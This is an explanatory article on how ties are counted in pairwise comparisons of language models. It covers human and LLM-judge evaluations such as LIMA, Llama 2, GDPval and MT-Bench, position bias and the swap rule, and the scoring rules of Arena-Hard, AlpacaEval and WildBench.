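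The tie option itself can make an even larger difference. *LIMIT* (2023) used the same 300 prompts to compare other models, again with GPT-4 as the judge but with instructions from AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation tool. Each comparison had 1 to 5 ties, at most 1.7% of prompts, and the researchers discarded them. With LIMA's instructions, between 15% and 26% of prompts ended in a tie. The models were different, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop, but LIMA's wording invited ties by asking for a significant difference. Reporting wins plus ties instead of wins alone added at least 15 percentage points in LIMA's comparisons and would have added less than two in LIMIT's.

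### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT

Touvron and colleagues collected 1,917 single-turn prompts and 2,256 longer conversations for the comparison with ChatGPT. None of them tested coding or reasoning. Three people judged which answer in each pair was better, meaning helpful while also safe and honest. They chose from seven labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "About the same" in the middle.

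Anyone converting the seven labels into wins, ties and losses must also decide whether to count only "about the same" as a tie or to include "slightly better". Touvron and colleagues do not specify which labels they counted as ties or how they combined the three ratings. Their raters agreed least on close contests such as this one, scoring about 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the 31.5% may therefore be pairs on which the raters would have split if forced to choose.

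Touvron and colleagues described Llama 2-Chat as competitive with ChatGPT, which is a fair summary of a lead of 3.5 percentage points. Reported alone, its win rate of 36% in the same comparison would look like a defeat. Its 67.5% for wins plus ties would look like a large victory, but ChatGPT's wins plus ties came to 64%.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, had an effect larger than that lead. ChatGPT first had the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat. In a second run without it for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's wins rose from 36% to 44%. The win rate alone does not show how much worse ChatGPT did, because the extra eight points could have come from ties or from ChatGPT's wins. Llama 2-Chat's half-win score rose to about 56% if they all came from ties, and to about 60% if they all came from ChatGPT's wins.

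The number of ties also depends on the criterion raters use. On factual questions, Touvron and colleagues noticed that raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style even when both models had answered correctly. Those pairs would have been ties if the raters had judged only accuracy.

*Llama 2* also reports comparisons judged by GPT-4. The chart of these at the front of the paper excludes ties, unlike the human win rates. Elsewhere, the paper reports a win rate of more than 60% over ChatGPT with GPT-4 as the judge. If that figure also excludes ties, the comparable human result is 52.6%, Llama 2's share of the votes that weren't ties, rather than the 36% that the paper quotes. Most of the apparent disagreement between people and GPT-4 would then come from the treatment of ties.

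### When both answers are safe refusals

Ties should be especially common in comparisons of harmlessness, because a judge has little reason to prefer either model when both refuse a dangerous request. Touvron and colleagues compared models on safety, but their pairwise results exclude ties, so readers can't recompute them under rules that count ties.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 dangerous requests, and both refuse safely 900 times. In the other 100, the judge finds the first model safer 70 times and the second 30 times. The first model scores 7% on wins alone, 52% under the half-win rule, 70% on decisive votes and 97% on wins plus ties. The second model scores 93% on wins plus ties, which looks excellent even though it loses more than twice as often as it wins.

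A safety team most needs the number of harmful answers, which none of these percentages gives. To measure it, Touvron and colleagues had people check each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts separately for violations. Checking answers separately avoids the question of ties and also catches pairs in which both answers are equally harmful.

### Two equal systems both score above 50%

If two systems are identical and a judge ties a share $t$ of the pairs, each wins half of what is left. Each system's wins plus ties then come to

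$$\frac{1 - t}{2} + t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

With 25% ties, as in LIMA's comparisons with GPT-4 and Bard, two identical systems would each win or tie 62.5% of the time. LIMA's 58% against Bard is below that. Llama 2-Chat's 67.5% against ChatGPT is just above the 65.75% expected of identical systems at that comparison's tie rate, so its lead is small.

Ties count for both systems, so their win-or-tie rates add up to 100% plus the tie rate, and both can exceed 50%. Bard was at least as good as LIMA 67% of the time, and LIMA was at least as good as Bard 58% of the time. Even a system that clearly loses can win or tie most comparisons. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on the 1,000 longest answers in the Alpaca data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the LIMA-trained model won 28.3% of comparisons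 and lost 46.3%, but it won or tied 53.7%.

A rising tie rate can also be mistaken for progress. As Meta's Llama 2-Chat improved during development, the people labelling its training data more often reported that they were unsure or that one answer was only negligibly better. If ties between two equally good systems rise from 10% to 30%, each system's wins plus ties rise from 55% to 65%, even though neither has become better than the other. A careless judge or a vaguer instruction would inflate the figure in the same way.

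Evaluators can remove most of this confusion by publishing the tie rate next to the headline score, which lets readers calculate every other score.

### GDPval and the line for matching experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or designing a cable reel. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks and completed them, taking nearly seven hours per task. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared that work with a model's without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), they rated the model's work "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human's.

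Each model produced three attempts per task, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally named itself and other models had recognisable styles.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% for wins plus ties. OpenAI announced that the model's work was as good as or better than the professionals' in just under half the tasks. The professionals won the other 52.4% outright, so Opus 4.1 trails them under any rule for counting ties.

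News coverage treated 50% as the line for matching experts. For one group of file types, The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Opus 4.1 "matches human professionals at 50 percent". If that figure includes ties, as the headline figure does, the professionals won the other half of the comparisons, and the model won as many as they did only if there were no ties.

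The real line depends on the tie rate. The table gives the wins-plus-ties figure that a model needs before it reaches 50% under each of the other rules:

| Ties | To reach 50% on wins plus ties | To reach 50% on half-win score or decisive votes | To reach 50% on wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Later models score well above the first of these lines. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure combines wins and ties, but it still limits the possible results under the other rules. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost if ties were below 69.8%, and it won more than half of all comparisons if ties were below 34.9%.

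A smaller share of ties would put Gemini 3.1 Pro behind the professionals. With ties at 25%, it would have won 42.3% of comparisons and lost 32.7%, putting it ahead under the half-win rule but below 50% on wins alone. With ties above 34.6%, it would have lost more often than it won.

The order of the models is less certain than their lead over the professionals. GPT-5.5 is 1.9 percentage points above GPT-5.4 on wins plus ties. Counting a tie as half a win subtracts half the tie rate from each model's score, so GPT-5.4 would be ahead if GPT-5.5's tie rate were more than 3.8 points higher than GPT-5.4's. Counting only wins subtracts the whole tie rate, so a difference of more than 1.9 points would be enough.

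### Good enough to replace the expert

The argument for counting wins plus ties is that an employer who wants a report can use the model's as long as it is as good as one a professional would write. On this view, counting a tie as half a win would understate how often the model could stand in for the professional.

Patwardhan and colleagues put this into numbers by imagining an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it falls short. The expected time is

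$$M + R + (1 - w)H,$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time for the review, $H$ is the time the expert needs to do the task alone and $w$ is the chance that the model's work passes. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%, so the expected time was about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times.

GDPval defines $w$ as the rate at which graders rated the model's work better than the human's. Taken literally, this means the expert redoes every task on which the model tied, which defeats the purpose of the calculation. If GPT-5 had tied on another 10% of tasks and the expert accepted those results, the expected time would fall to about 320 minutes and the speed-up would rise to 1.26.

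Under this formula, trying the model saves time whenever $w$ is greater than $(M + R)/H$, which is about 28% for GPT-5, so 50% has no special importance for substitution. A shorter review would lower that figure, and a shorter task with an equally long review would raise it. An employer choosing between the model and a second professional needs a different comparison. If the two professionals were equally good and graders called 20% of their comparisons ties, the second would score 60% on wins plus ties against the first, so a model at 50% would be a worse replacement than the second professional.

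Wins plus ties can also understate a model's usefulness, because work that loses to an expert's may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These reviewers rated about 29% of the results bad or catastrophic. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings, unlike the first grader, they preferred the model's work. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if those ratings are typical, at least 82% of its work was usable.

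An employer who could accept all of that work would need about 185 minutes per task by the same formula, less than half the time an expert working alone would need. But about 3% of the losses were catastrophic, with errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, and the formula leaves out the consequences of such mistakes. Pairwise votes record a catastrophic answer and a slightly weaker one as the same loss, however the evaluator counts ties.

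## Ties made by swapping the order of answers in MT-Bench

A judge that always names a winner can still produce ties. In MT-Bench, a language model judges each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and many ties come from verdicts that contradict each other.

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no alignment training. Language models judged every pair, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on a sample of the pairs. Both kinds of judge could declare a tie, but Zheng and colleagues told the human voters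 to do so sparingly.

Position bias can decide which model wins a comparison overall. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge and could make the weaker Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by changing the order of the answers.

As a precaution, Zheng and colleagues use the swap rule, which gives a model a win only if the judge prefers its answer in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore also counts as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends recording inconsistent judgments as ties.

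### How often the judges contradicted themselves

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and asked three language models to compare the two answers in both orders:

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
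| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The same model wrote both answers, so the test is unusually hard and a tie is a reasonable verdict on most pairs. Contradictions were rarer when different models wrote the answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of the questions when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B. The swap rule therefore turned about a third of the verdicts in the closest matchup into ties, but almost none in the most uneven one.

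Consistency also depended on the subject. It was 86% for mathematics and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. A benchmark with more essay questions would produce more ties from the same models and judge.

### Agreement with people, with and without ties

The best-known result from MT-Bench is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. That figure covers only decisive votes. The table also gives the agreement when ties count as verdicts, including those made by the swap rule:

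| | Ties included | Decisive votes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 matches people about as well as they match one another in both columns, so that conclusion does not depend on leaving out ties, although the level of agreement does. On the first questions, Zheng and colleagues compared 1,343 pairs of verdicts, each with one from GPT-4 and one from a person. Both verdicts named a winner in 859 pairs. Based on the rounded percentages, the winner was the same in about 730 of those pairs and different in about 130. In the other 484 pairs, both verdicts were ties about 155 times, and only one was a tie about 330 times.

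Leaving out ties thus removes about 330 disagreements and only about 155 agreements. It also makes guessing easier, since a judge has two options instead of three, but this does not explain the whole rise in agreement. GPT-4's agreement is 49% of the way from chance to perfect with ties included, and 70% without them.

An evaluator who drops ties before scoring models can reasonably rely on the 85% agreement figure. If ties count as half-wins, the scores also depend on whether the judge declares ties in the right cases, and GPT-4 agreed with people much less on ties than on winners.

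Counting only decisive votes can also make a poor judge look nearly as good as a better one. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voters' winners 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, agreement fell to 64%, 53% and 54%. GPT-4 and the voter both named a winner in 63% of the comparisons, but Claude and the voter did so in only 48%. The 84% excludes Claude's main weakness, its frequent failure to produce a winner, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to position bias.

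The same problem affects tests of newer judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench. The models agreed with 79% to 85% of the human verdicts that named a winner, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference between percentage agreement and kappa to chance, but chance probably explains less than half of it. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement, which would give a kappa of about 0.70 if decisive votes split evenly between the two sides. Its kappa was 0.51, most likely because the calculation included ties.

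### How position bias becomes a tie threshold

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by an amount $d$, which is negative if A is worse, and the judge adds a bonus $b$ to whichever answer comes first. The judge prefers A when A comes first if $d + b > 0$, and when A comes second if $d - b > 0$. The results are then:

- A wins in both orders if $d > b$.
- B wins in both orders if $d < -b$.
- The first answer wins each time if $d$ lies between $-b$ and $b$, and the swap rule records a tie.

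The bonus for the first answer acts as a threshold, like the one in Rao and Kupper's tie model. In that model, the judge cannot detect a small difference. Here, the judge may detect the difference but still contradict itself when the answers are swapped, because the difference is smaller than the bonus. A bonus for the second answer has the same effect.

Suppose $b = 1$ and A is better than B by 0.5 on six of ten prompts and worse by 2 on the other four. An unbiased judge gives A six wins and four losses. Under the swap rule, the six small advantages fall below the threshold and become ties, while the four large deficits remain losses. A's half-win score drops from 60% to 30%, and B now leads.

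The reversal is not necessarily a mistake, because A's answers are worse than B's by 0.5 on average. Its four bad answers outweigh its six slightly better ones. Unlike the unbiased count, the swap rule counts an answer as better only if it is better by a clear margin. That margin depends on the judge's bias rather than on a choice by the evaluator. A judge with a bonus of 0.4 would have put A ahead by six to four.

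Such a reversal needs a lopsided pattern of advantages. Suppose instead that the differences between two models follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 in A's favour and a standard deviation of 1. A then leads whatever the bonus, but the size of its lead depends on both the judge and the counting rule:

| Bonus for the first answer | Ties under the swap rule | A's lead with ties as half-wins (Elo) | A's lead with ties dropped (Elo) |
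|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 140 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 124 | 199 |
| 1 | 62% | 86 | 266 |

A more biased judge makes the models look closer together under the half-win rule and further apart when the evaluator drops ties. Two laboratories could publish leads of 86 and 266 points even if they used the same prompts, answers and swap rule.

A fixed bonus is a simplification, because it would make the first of two identical answers always win, whereas the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested always declared identical answers tied. Zhao and colleagues found the same when they showed two identical plain answers in both orders to the judges most sensitive to order. Those judges had been sensitive to order only when one of the answers displayed citations. The bias seems to take effect only when the answers visibly differ.

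### Other ways to deal with position bias

An evaluator can do several other things with a judge that favours the first answer. In the example with ten prompts, they give these results:

| Method | A's wins | Ties | A's losses | A's half-win score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| Swap rule | 0 | 6 | 4 | 30% |
| Drop contradictory pairs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Random order, on average | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30% |
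| A always first | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| A always second | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Average the margins from both orders | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |

Showing A first every time gives the right answer here only by luck, because the bonus is too small to make up for A's four bad answers.

Choosing the order at random needs only one call to the judge per prompt. Zheng and colleagues call this the more aggressive approach and consider it effective on a large scale. Neither model gains from its position on average, but A still scores only 30%, because each of its six small advantages counts only when A comes first. When the judge always names a winner, random order gives the same average score as the swap rule with ties as half-wins. But because the judge sees each pair of answers in only one order, an evaluator cannot tell how many of the wins depended on position.

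Dropping contradictory pairs removes the closest comparisons, which is why it widened the gap in the bell-curve example. It also leaves fewer verdicts. If GPT-4 gives contradictory verdicts on a third of the 80 questions, about 53 remain.

Averaging both orders works only if the judge reports how much better an answer is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2, when the first-listed response is much better, to −2, when the second is. If $v_1$ is the score with the candidate answer first and $v_2$ the score with it second, then

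$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2},$$

where $q$ is the judge's preference for the candidate and $b$ is its bias towards the first position. For one DeepSeek judge, the average bias was −0.33, a third of a step towards the second response. The calculation assumes that the steps are equally large, and it can go wrong near the ends of the scale, where a bonus cannot raise the score any further.

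If the judge reports only a winner, averaging gives each model half a win when the two verdicts are opposite, as the swap rule does under half-win counting. But when the judge picks A in one order and calls a tie in the other, averaging gives A three quarters of a win, while the swap rule gives it half.

Asking the judge the same question many times in one order does not remove the bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs while clearly favouring one position.

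Repeating the comparison in both orders can help if the judge's verdicts vary. Suppose its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ in log-odds. A then wins about 82% of the calls when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so with enough calls the evaluator would correctly count the prompt as a win for A instead of a tie. Capable judges vary too little for this to be practical. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their most common verdict in more than 95% of repeated calls, even at a setting that encourages varied output.

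Another remedy is to estimate the bias from many comparisons and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) adds the order of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, as Davidson and Beaver did for paired comparisons in 1977. Glickman's chess model handles White's advantage in a similar way. But a single estimate of the bias cannot fit every prompt when the same judge is far less consistent on essays than on mathematics.

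Zheng and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias itself by adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency on the hard test rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, which would cut the contradictory pairs by more than a third. GPT-4's agreement with people hardly changed. For GPT-3.5, the examples moved the bias from the first answer to the second.

### Contradictions are most common between close answers

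If position bias acts as a threshold, judges should contradict themselves mainly on answers of similar quality. Shi and colleagues tested this with 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Each judge compared many models with a fixed baseline, seeing the answers in both orders. Consistency was lowest for models that won about half their comparisons and higher for those that won or lost most of them. Prompt length had very little influence on consistency.

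Part of that pattern follows from how Shi and colleagues measured quality, because low consistency makes the measured gap small even when the real gap is large. They used the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and counted each contradictory pair as half a win. If a judge is consistent on 60% of the pairs, the other 40% add 20 points to the model's win rate, which must therefore lie between 20% and 80%. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would put all models at 50%, however much they differed.

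*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the gap with human ratings. Six language models compared pairs of school texts for readability and pairs of student essays for quality, with each pair shown in both orders. All six were more consistent on the quarter of pairs that people rated furthest apart than on the quarter they rated closest. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, was consistent on 66% of the closest readability pairs and 96% of the furthest. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found a weaker link in the same direction for pairs of research papers, using the gap between their review scores.

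Ties between close texts do little damage to a ranking when many other pairs are far apart. On the readability task, Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory answers on 78% of the pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, but their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all judges and both tasks, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking accuracy well, but overall consistency did not predict it reliably.

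That result is less reassuring for a comparison between two leading models. The school texts ranged from easy to hard, so even Gemma could roughly place most of them by comparing them with texts of very different difficulty. Two strong models often give similar answers to most prompts. An evaluator comparing only those two sees few clear differences in quality, and the swap rule can remove much of the evidence about which is better.

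### Position bias in newer judges

Stronger models have not eliminated the contradictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the small Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, let eight judges declare a tie. Swapping the order changed their verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the most consistent judge. Long answers seem especially difficult to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 56% of the pairs in one data set.

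Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge leaned towards one position on MT-Bench. Some newer models leaned very little, with the first answer's share of wins differing from one half by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. If a judge always names a winner, it must contradict itself on a share of pairs at least twice its lean, which would be at least 16.6% for GPT-5.4. A judge with almost no lean could still contradict itself often by favouring the first answer on some prompts and the second on others.

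A judge's bias on one task is also a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored one position by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced on the same material, with counts of 68 and 38, respectively.

The layout of the prompt can reverse the direction of position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of the pairs. When the article came after them, it chose the second in both orders for 26% and the first for 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of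 judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Letting the judge declare a tie might seem to solve the problem, since it no longer has to pick a winner when it cannot tell the answers apart. Zarei and colleagues found that it often made verdicts less consistent. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results with the article first:

| | Must pick a winner | May declare a tie |
|---|---|---|
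| Same winner in both orders | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Opposite winners | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Winner in one order, tie in the other | not possible | 26.4% |
| Tie in both orders | not possible | 12.6% |

The tie option halved the outright contradictions but nearly doubled the ties under the swap rule, from 27% to 52% of the pairs. The judge itself called a tie in both orders for only a quarter of those tied pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, shows a similar mixture. On English answers, its judges chose the same position in both orders for 21% of the pairs and were inconsistent in another way for 19%, presumably by choosing a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

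Zarei and colleagues got the most consistent verdicts by combining the tie option with a written analysis before each decision. The judges considered informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency separately. The combination cut the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with separate judgments that had neither feature. But the same summary won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of the comparisons, so the swap rule would record a tie on the rest. Most of these were consistent verdicts, with a tie in both orders. Without human votes on the same summaries, Zarei and colleagues could not determine whether people would also have called them equal.

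## Ties in the automatic win rates of Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench

In Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench, a language model compares each system with one or more fixed baselines. All three benchmarks count a tie as half a win or its equivalent, but they differ in how often ties occur and how much a win counts. These differences are enough for the benchmarks to rank different systems first.

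| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 805 | 1,024 |
| Baseline | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B |
| Verdict | One of five labels, in each order | A probability, in one random order | One of five labels |
| Clear win | Three wins | The judge's probability | +100 |
| Slight win | One win | The judge's probability | +50 |
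| Tie | Half a win for each side | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correction for length | Optional, by regression | By regression | Some slight wins become ties |

### Arena-Hard counts a clear win three times

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. Their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to each prompt before comparing the two it receives. It then rates one answer significantly or slightly better, or declares a tie. It compares every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

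The benchmark's scoring script enters a "significantly better" verdict as three wins by default, a "slightly better" verdict as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to these results and converts each model's strength into a win rate against the baseline. Because every comparison involves the same baseline, the fit reduces to a simple fraction. If a model has $W$ clear wins, $w$ slight wins, $t$ ties, $l$ slight losses and $L$ clear losses, its score is

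$$\frac{3W + w + t/2}{3W + w + t + l + 3L}.$$

Unlike MT-Bench's swap rule, Arena-Hard scores the judgments from the two answer orders separately. If the judge clearly prefers a model's answer in one order and slightly prefers the baseline's in the other, MT-Bench would record a tie. Arena-Hard counts the clear preference as three wins and the slight one as one loss, which gives the model a 75% win rate.

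The blog post *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that big losses should lower a score more than small ones, and that this helped to separate models. The score then depends on how readily the judge uses the strongest labels. Suppose a model has 10% clear wins, 20% slight wins, 10% ties, 30% slight losses and 30% clear losses. It scores 30.6%, but it would score 35% if the judge labelled every clear win or loss as slight.

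Claude 3 Opus was lenient in this way when Li and colleagues tried it as the judge. It tended not to rate any answer as significantly better, and Yi-34B-Chat scored 46.6%, compared with 23.1% under GPT-4 Turbo. Leniency explains only part of the difference, because Claude also missed errors that GPT-4 Turbo caught. The two judges' labels were at most one step apart in 80% of cases, but this counts a tie and a slight win as agreement.

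Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, which is consistent with averaging five evenly spaced labels over two answer orders. GPT-4o scores 0.668 there and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.666. On the leaderboard that Li and colleagues published, Claude leads by 79.3% to 79.2%. Both gaps are too small to show that one model is better, since the leaderboard's margins of error are about two points. Both models score more than 12 points lower in the AIMS version than on the leaderboard, probably because the extra weight on clear wins was removed.

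### AlpacaEval replaces verdicts with probabilities

AlpacaEval's judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, names the better answer with a single token, and the software reads the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two possible tokens. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model, averaged over 805 instructions. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval* package uses this probability-weighted version of the judge by default.

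AlpacaEval averages the judge's preference probabilities, so it doesn't need a separate label for ties. A probability of exactly 0.5 counts as half a win, and a weak preference counts as slightly more or less than half. If the judge gives a model a 45% chance on each of 100 prompts, the model's win rate is 45%. It would be 0% if the more probable answer counted as the winner, and 50% if every pair counted as a tie.

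The fraction measures the judge's confidence, not how much better one answer is. A judge can be 99% confident that one answer is slightly better. GPT-4 rarely changed its verdict when Shi and colleagues repeated their calls to it. If AlpacaEval's judge is equally decisive, most of its preferences are close to 0 or 1, and few pairs count as even close to a tie.

Position bias can also turn a close pair into a nearly full win, because AlpacaEval shows each pair only once, in a random order. A reader cannot recover a tie rate from the published win rate, because a score of 50% could come from an even preference on all 805 prompts or from equal numbers of confident wins and losses.

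### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

Dubois and colleagues found that a model could raise its win rate by writing more. The baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when it was told to be concise, and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction leaves the judge's preferences alone and fits a regression to them. The predicted probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

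$$\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the overall difference between the models, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much length matters, and the last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so making an already long answer longer has little effect. The software computes the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities.

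Suppose two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1. The regression then predicts a 68% preference for the longer answer. Without the length term, the prediction is 50%, the value of a tie. The correction is therefore gradual and can change the weight of any preference, including a confident one.

Length control removed a lead that Claude 2.1 gained over a 2023 version of GPT-4 by giving longer answers. With standard prompts, their plain win rates were 15.7% and 15.8%. Asking only Claude for more detail raised its rate to 24.4%. After length control, Claude with the detailed prompt scored 30.3% and GPT-4 with the standard prompt scored 30.2%. Claude's length-controlled win rate was still five points higher with the longer answers, which may have contained more useful information.

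Developers could still influence the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports rates from 23% to 29% for one model, depending on the answer length requested in its instructions.

### WildBench turns some slight wins into ties

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks chosen from real conversations between users and chatbots. For each task, the judge receives a checklist of 5 to 10 questions about what a good answer should contain. The judge can rate either answer as much better or slightly better than the other, or call a tie, which it is instructed to do "sparingly".

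In WildBench, a model's reward is +1 for a clear win, +0.5 for a slight win, 0 for a tie, -0.5 for a slight loss and -1 for a clear loss. The official code repository, Ai2's *WildBench*, multiplies these values by 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so a tie is halfway between a clear win and a clear loss. The main score averages the rewards against the three baselines.

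A length rule also creates ties. If the judge slightly prefers an answer that is more than $K$ characters longer than the other, the software changes the verdict to a tie. Slight wins for shorter answers stand, as do all clear wins. Setting $K$ to infinity turns the rule off. Lin and colleagues let visitors to their online leaderboard choose $K$, so readers who like concise answers can set it lower.

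In such a tie, the judge slightly preferred one answer, but the evaluator overruled that preference because it suspects that length caused it. This is reasonable when the extra text is padding, but it discards a real difference when the longer answer is slightly better because it is more complete. The cut-off is also abrupt. With $K$ at 500, an answer judged slightly better earns half a point if it is 500 characters longer than the other, and nothing if it is 501 characters longer.

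Small changes of this kind can decide the order of models with similar scores. Without the length rule, Llama 3 70B scored 21.0 on the 100-point scale and Claude 3 Opus scored 20.1. If the rule removed about 55 more slight wins from Llama than from Claude, less than 2% of the 3,072 comparisons behind each score, their scores would be equal. The order also depends on the baseline, since Claude was ahead against Claude 3 Haiku and Llama was ahead against the other two.

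### Ten verdicts under three rules

Suppose a judge compares two systems, X and Y, with the same baseline on ten prompts:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 3 | 0 |
| Slight wins | 0 | 5 |
| Ties | 2 | 2 |
| Slight losses | 5 | 3 |

We assume that the judge gives the same verdicts in both orders. For AlpacaEval, we also assume that it assigns a probability of 95% to a clear winner, 80% to a slight winner, and 50% to each answer in a tie. For WildBench, we use one baseline and assume that two of Y's slight wins came from answers more than 500 characters longer than the baseline's.

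| Rule | System X | System Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule, all wins equal | 40% | 60% | Y |
| Arena-Hard | 62.5% | 60% | X |
| AlpacaEval, without length control | 48.5% | 56% | Y |
| WildBench, without the length rule | +5 | +10 | Y |
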